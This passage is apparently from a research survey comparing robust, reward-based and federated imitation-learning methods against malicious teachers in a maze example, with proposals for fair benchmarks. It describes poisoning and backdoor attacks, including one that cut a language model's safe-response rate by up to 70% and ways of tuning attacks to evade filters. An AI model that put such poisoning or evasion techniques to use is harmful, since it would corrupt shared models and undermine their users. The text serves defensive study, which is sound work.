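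This gives an attacker more freedom than attackers had in Alipanah and Pant's experiments, where every malicious demonstration had to be a run that someone could carry out. A federated attacker can report 1,000 visits to the cliff in a run of ten steps. The server can reject impossible totals like this and apply a trimmed mean to the rest, but it can't check whether plausible totals come from real runs.

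Privacy measures can make such checks harder. *Federated Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Smart ICUs with Differential Privacy* (2023) aims to keep hospital data confidential. Differential privacy adds random noise to make it hard to infer an individual record from what a participant shares. The noise also spreads out the honest messages, so a filter needs a wider threshold and bad messages are harder to detect.

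### Why predictions limit an attacker

Participants can also share the actions they would take rather than the details of their models. The server sends them a set of states, they return a probability for each action in each state, and a common learner trains on the combined answers. This resembles querying several teachers at once, and it allows the participants' models to have completely different designs.

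Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta, in *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (ICLR 2025), found that such methods resist bad participants remarkably well. A false gradient can be arbitrarily large, but probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If a share $\alpha$ of the participants is bad and $q$ stands for average predictions, the server's plain average is

$$\bar q = (1-\alpha)\,q_{\text{honest}} + \alpha\,q_{\text{bad}},$$

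so the attack can change the probability of any action by at most $\alpha$.

That is enough to do harm when honest participants are unsure. The best action stays ahead only if honest participants prefer it to the runner-up by more than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, which is 43 percentage points when 30% of participants are bad ($\alpha = 0.3$). If honest participants split 60/40 between two exits, three colluding participants out of ten can change the combined split to 42/58 by all backing the less popular exit. They can also answer honestly in most states and lie only where the honest answers are close.

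Roux and colleagues exploited this kind of weakness in two attacks that broke existing defences. They also designed a new defence and a way to disguise attacks. They studied classification, where one wrong answer doesn't affect the next question. In a control task, the learner's errors can take it to states that the server never queried.

The protection also depends on what participants predict. In FedHQL, a 2023 method for federated Q-learning, the server learns from participants' estimates of each action's value, but participants don't reveal their model's design or how they trained it. Unlike probabilities, these values have no natural limit, so a bad participant could report a value of a million for a terrible action. A server that knows the largest possible return could cap such reports, but FedHQL was designed to help participants with different models learn from each other, not to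 resist attackers.

### Tests with malicious teachers

Researchers have tested federated imitation against malicious teachers on text, where the next word is the action. In *How to Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2020) trained a next-word predictor on Reddit posts, with users as the participants. They showed that an attacker could make the model complete particular sentences with endings the attacker chose, by scaling up its message so that it survived the averaging.

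*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning of Large Language Models* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack on fine-tuning. Participants trained a shared language model on example answers, and the malicious ones used harmful answers. The attack cut the rate of safe responses by up to 70%. Existing defences, including robust aggregation, recovered at most 4 percentage points, while further training on safe examples after the attack recovered up to 69. Harmful answers may be hard to filter because they produce gradients of ordinary size, much like those of any participant with unusual data.

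*Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) is probably the closest test for physical tasks. In it, participants jointly trained a model to predict a vehicle's path, and common defences failed to stop an attack that changed the prediction when a trigger was present. But the model never drove, so the test couldn't show whether its errors would compound. For robots and other control tasks, there seems to be no published test in which a policy learns from federated demonstrations, some of them malicious, and then acts on its own.

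## Robust, federated and standard methods compared

No published study seems to compare standard, robust and federated methods on the same task with the same bad teachers. A few compare two of the three, or one of them with methods that use rewards.

### Direct comparisons

Pandian and Baheri used the same corrupted recordings of four simulated robots to train plain behaviour cloning, their own weighted cloning, and BCQ and BRAC, which also learn from the recorded rewards. Plain cloning fell below half of its clean-data return when about 40% of the runs were corrupted, and BCQ and BRAC did so between 40% and 60%. Weighted cloning still kept over 80% of its clean-data return in that range. The figure for plain cloning is uncertain, because the paper also describes a steady decline that would reach one half only at 62.5% corruption.

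Because BRAC uses rewards, false rewards can harm it. When the researchers inverted the rewards, its return fell below −1,000 on two robots. Plain cloning ignores rewards, so this attack doesn't affect it. Weighted cloning's lead is harder to interpret because it alone had a trusted set, made up of 20% of the expert runs, and the comparison includes no clone trained only on that set.

*BAFFLE* (2022) compared plain cloning with eight algorithms that use rewards, training them on recordings that contained a backdoor. The tasks were to control three walking or hopping robots and a simulated car. The researchers trained a policy to earn as little reward as possible. They then replaced 10% of the recorded steps with steps that combined a trigger, that policy's action and a false reward higher than three quarters of the real ones. Without the trigger, average returns were only 3.4% lower than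 after training on clean data. Showing the trigger for 20 consecutive steps cut average returns by 47% to 65%, depending on the task.

Averaged over the four tasks, plain cloning lost 59.9% of its score, and the eight algorithms that use rewards lost between 44.0% and 65.3%. Four of those eight lost more than plain cloning, although the paper calls plain cloning more vulnerable. The algorithm that lost least had learned little to begin with, scoring 496 on the hopping robot, where the best agent trained on clean data scored 3,559. Recorded rewards therefore gave little protection against an attacker who could also falsify them.

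The main comparison between federated and standard learning comes from Fan and colleagues. Ten participants, three of them bad, did better than one honest participant learning alone. But the study counted episodes per participant, so the seven honest participants together had seven times as much experience as the lone learner. A stronger baseline would train one learner on all the honest episodes. *Federated Ensemble-Directed Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares federated methods with training on pooled data, for participants whose recordings differ in quality, but it includes no attackers.

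### Why scores from separate papers cannot be ranked

These two-way comparisons can't be reliably combined into one ranking, because scores differ between papers even when the data sets have the same name. *BAFFLE* and Pandian and Baheri both use recordings called walker2d-medium. In *BAFFLE*, the best of nine algorithms scored 3,596 on the clean recordings. In Pandian and Baheri's tests, plain cloning scored about 4,500, even though they added noise to the states in every run. The set-ups must differ in some way that affects scores more than the corruption does.

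Percentage losses can also mislead because they depend on the scale used. *BAFFLE* measures losses on a scale from the worst agent to the best. In the driving task, one algorithm's return fell from 31 to 7, a drop of 77%, but this counts as only 13.8% because the scale runs from −143 to 440. Pandian and Baheri instead divide each return by the same method's return on clean data.

The studies also tested different kinds of corruption. Liu and colleagues changed up to 20% of samples at random, Pandian and Baheri corrupted whole runs, and Fan and colleagues let 30% of participants send false gradients. Tolerating 30% faulty participants is therefore not necessarily a stronger result than tolerating 20% corrupted samples.

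The table therefore compares each family's requirements and theoretical guarantees. Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of bad samples and $\alpha$ is the share of bad participants.

| Method | What the learner receives | Reward needed? | Largest tolerable bad share | Error left with unlimited data | Interaction needed | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | Pooled demonstrations | No | None guaranteed | Grows with $\varepsilon$ | None | Noise, backdoors |
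| Robust losses (Robust Behavior Cloning) | Pooled demonstrations | No | One third of samples | Grows with $\varepsilon$ | None | Random or extreme actions in random samples |
| Teacher scoring (ILEED) | Demonstrations with teacher labels | No | No fixed limit; depends on how teachers err | None if its model of teachers is right | None | Low skill and noise, no attackers |
| Reward-based selection (MAMBA, MAPS, RPI) | Teachers that act on request, and rewards | Yes | All but one teacher | None from bad teachers if value estimates become exact | Many episodes with the teachers | Partly trained programs, no attackers |
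| Federated filtering | Gradients or value estimates | Yes, by participants | Just under half of participants | None if each honest participant's data keep growing | Episodes by every participant | Random, reversed and filter-aware messages |

"Unlimited data" means more samples in the rows for cloning and robust losses, but more data from each honest participant in the row for federated filtering. ILEED's guarantee also depends on coverage, because Beliaev and colleagues assume that every teacher visits every state with some probability.

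### The maze with three and then six malicious teachers

Suppose that the malicious teachers always take the wrong exit and that all ten teachers supply equal amounts of data. The average scores out of 10 are:

| Method | Three malicious | Six malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning, sampling its actions | 7 | 4 |
| Plain cloning, taking the most common action | 10 | 0 |
| Robust loss: reweighting for five rounds | 9.9 | 1.2 |
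| Teacher scoring: ILEED | 10 | 0 |
| Reward-based selection | 10 | 10 |
| Federated cloning with a median | 10 | 0 |

When six of the ten teachers are malicious, most of the methods work as designed but imitate the malicious teachers. ILEED fits the data best when it treats those six as experts and the four honest teachers as random. A scoring method can avoid this if an expert checks a few decisions, as in LEOS-IL.

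Robust Behavior Cloning is less precise in this maze than reweighting. With 30% of the samples bad, its rule allows only batches of one sample. Among policies that almost always take one particular exit at each junction, one that is wrong at four junctions still agrees with 54% of the samples, so the median comparison ranks it no lower than a perfect policy. Optimizing the exact objective could therefore produce a policy that scores 6. With six malicious teachers, the objective ranks such policies higher when they are right at fewer than half of the junctions than when they are right at more than half.

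Reward-based selection needs one run from each teacher. Six of the ten runs score 0, and the learner follows one of the four teachers who scored 10. This would also work if nine of the ten teachers were malicious.

However, the learner must know which action earned each reward. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) considers a learner that sees an expert's outcomes and assumes they came from the best action. In the maze, such a learner would conclude from a malicious teacher's results that the best exit gives no reward. The paper proposes a way for the learner to judge how far to trust the expert.

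### Why federated filtering gives no guarantee with six

In the federated version, each teacher sends a gradient computed from its own demonstrations. At every junction, four gradients favour the correct exit and six favour the wrong one, so the median favours the wrong one. A trimmed mean that drops the four highest and four lowest values keeps only two, both from malicious teachers.

A better rule can't solve this, for the same reason that demonstrations alone can't settle the tie between plan A and plan B. If the rewards were swapped, the six would be honest and the four malicious, but the server would receive the same ten messages. A rule that always withstands four malicious participants must follow the six in that case. Because the messages are the same, it also follows the six in the original maze and scores 0.

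The filter by Fan and colleagues fails in this way. If the two groups are far enough apart, the six malicious messages pass its first step and the four honest ones don't.

Their server also runs episodes of its own and sees the rewards, which could in principle settle the matter. But the method uses those episodes only to adjust for how the policy has changed since the start of the round. On average, the update at the $n$-th step of a round is

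$$\nabla J(\theta_n) - \nabla J(\theta_0) + \mu,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the policy at the start of the round, $\theta_n$ the current policy, and $\mu$ the filtered gradient from the participants. If $\mu$ is wrong, the whole error, $\mu - \nabla J(\theta_0)$, remains in the update. The server could instead train one policy from each group's messages, try both and keep the better one. That would be reward-based selection, and it could score 10.

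Trusted data can also help a server with a malicious majority. *FedGuard* (2025) uses a small trusted seed set and tests its method with 10% to 90% of participants malicious. The tests involve image classification, and different participants use different attacks. Six teachers who agree on the same wrong exit are a harder case, because their messages support one another.

### A teacher who misbehaves only under a trigger

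Suppose instead that three teachers take the correct exit everywhere except at junctions with a red lamp. A red lamp appears in one of every 1,000 runs these three record, and the honest teachers never encounter one.

Plain cloning learns the wrong exit for the lamp. Robust losses don't detect the problem either, because the bad samples are too few to affect a median and no honest sample contradicts them. ILEED rates the three as good teachers for the same reason. The backdoor by Kalra and colleagues would be even harder to detect because every action in it was correct.

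Reward-based selection would detect these three teachers only if the lamp appeared in a trial. One run per teacher was enough to identify six malicious teachers, but it would have a 0.1% chance of catching any one of these three, and no chance if the attackers hang the lamp only after training.

A federated median might block the behaviour without anyone noticing it. If separate parameters control what the policy does at a lamp, the seven honest participants send zero for them, and the median is zero. The median removes honest warnings about ice in the same way. Counting only participants who have visited a state, as Maity and Mitra do, would keep those warnings but also admit the malicious reports about the lamp. In a neural network, where many situations share the same parameters, a median may not block the behaviour.

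Checking the trained policy is also unreliable. *BAFFLE* tested two detectors that look for unusual internal activity. Their average F1 score, which is 1 for perfect detection, was 0.14 on the robots and 0.34 on the car. A third detector flagged two of the 36 poisoned agents. Further training on clean recordings barely helped, raising the average return when the trigger was present by 8.1% in one task and by less in the other three.

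### What a fair test would need

*An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) compares eight aggregation rules against five attacks in the same settings. Earlier papers had used different data sets, attacks and training settings, which made their results hard to compare. No rule worked in every case. Some rules failed even without an attacker when participants had different kinds of data, so a fair test of imitation learning should include runs in which every teacher is honest.

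*Blades* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2022) tested six rules against six attacks on three data sets, in about 1,500 trials. It found that narrow tests may have made some defences look stronger than they are. The original tests of a rule called DnC suggested that it could withstand several attacks with up to 20% of participants malicious. In one *Blades* test, it failed with 5% malicious when an ordinary setting was changed so that each participant took 20 training steps between messages instead of one. *ByzFL* (2025) provides similar tools for varying the attacks, the training method and the way data is divided among participants.

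The experiments in *Blades* use classification. A benchmark for imitation would have to let the trained policy act, so that its errors can compound.

The benchmark should also include both wholly corrupted teachers and scattered corrupted samples, because the type of corruption can reverse the ranking of methods. If 30% of decisions in the maze were wrong, with the errors spread evenly over all ten teachers, taking the most common action would score 10, while the best teacher would average only 7. With six wholly malicious teachers, the most common action scores 0 and the best teacher scores 10. A benchmark with only one type of corruption would favour methods designed for that type.

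Tests should include attackers who know the defence. In tests by Fang and colleagues, the filter by Fan and colleagues withstood two earlier attacks but not the Normalized attack, which Fang and colleagues designed. In *Blades*, a rule called SignGuard stopped two attacks by checking the proportion of positive values in a message. Li and colleagues then altered the attacks to keep that proportion normal, which made SignGuard vulnerable. For reward-based selection, the equivalent attacker would be a teacher that earns high returns during the trials and misbehaves afterwards. The experiments on MAMBA, MAPS and RPI include no such teacher.

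Interaction budgets must be equal too. Behavioral cloning needs no new episodes, while MAMBA and its successors may run thousands with their teachers. A benchmark should count every episode, whether the learner, a teacher, a participant or the server runs it, and report returns at several budgets, including zero. It should also give all methods any trusted demonstrations and include a baseline trained only on those demonstrations.

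Average return is not enough to measure success. *Blades* covers only attacks that lower overall accuracy, so it can't show whether a defence stops a backdoor. In the side-branch example, honest teachers enter the branch in 1% of their runs. If one wrong action loses one point, a learner that enters the branch equally often and is always wrong there still averages 9.99 out of 10. A fair test would start some runs in the branch and report their scores separately.
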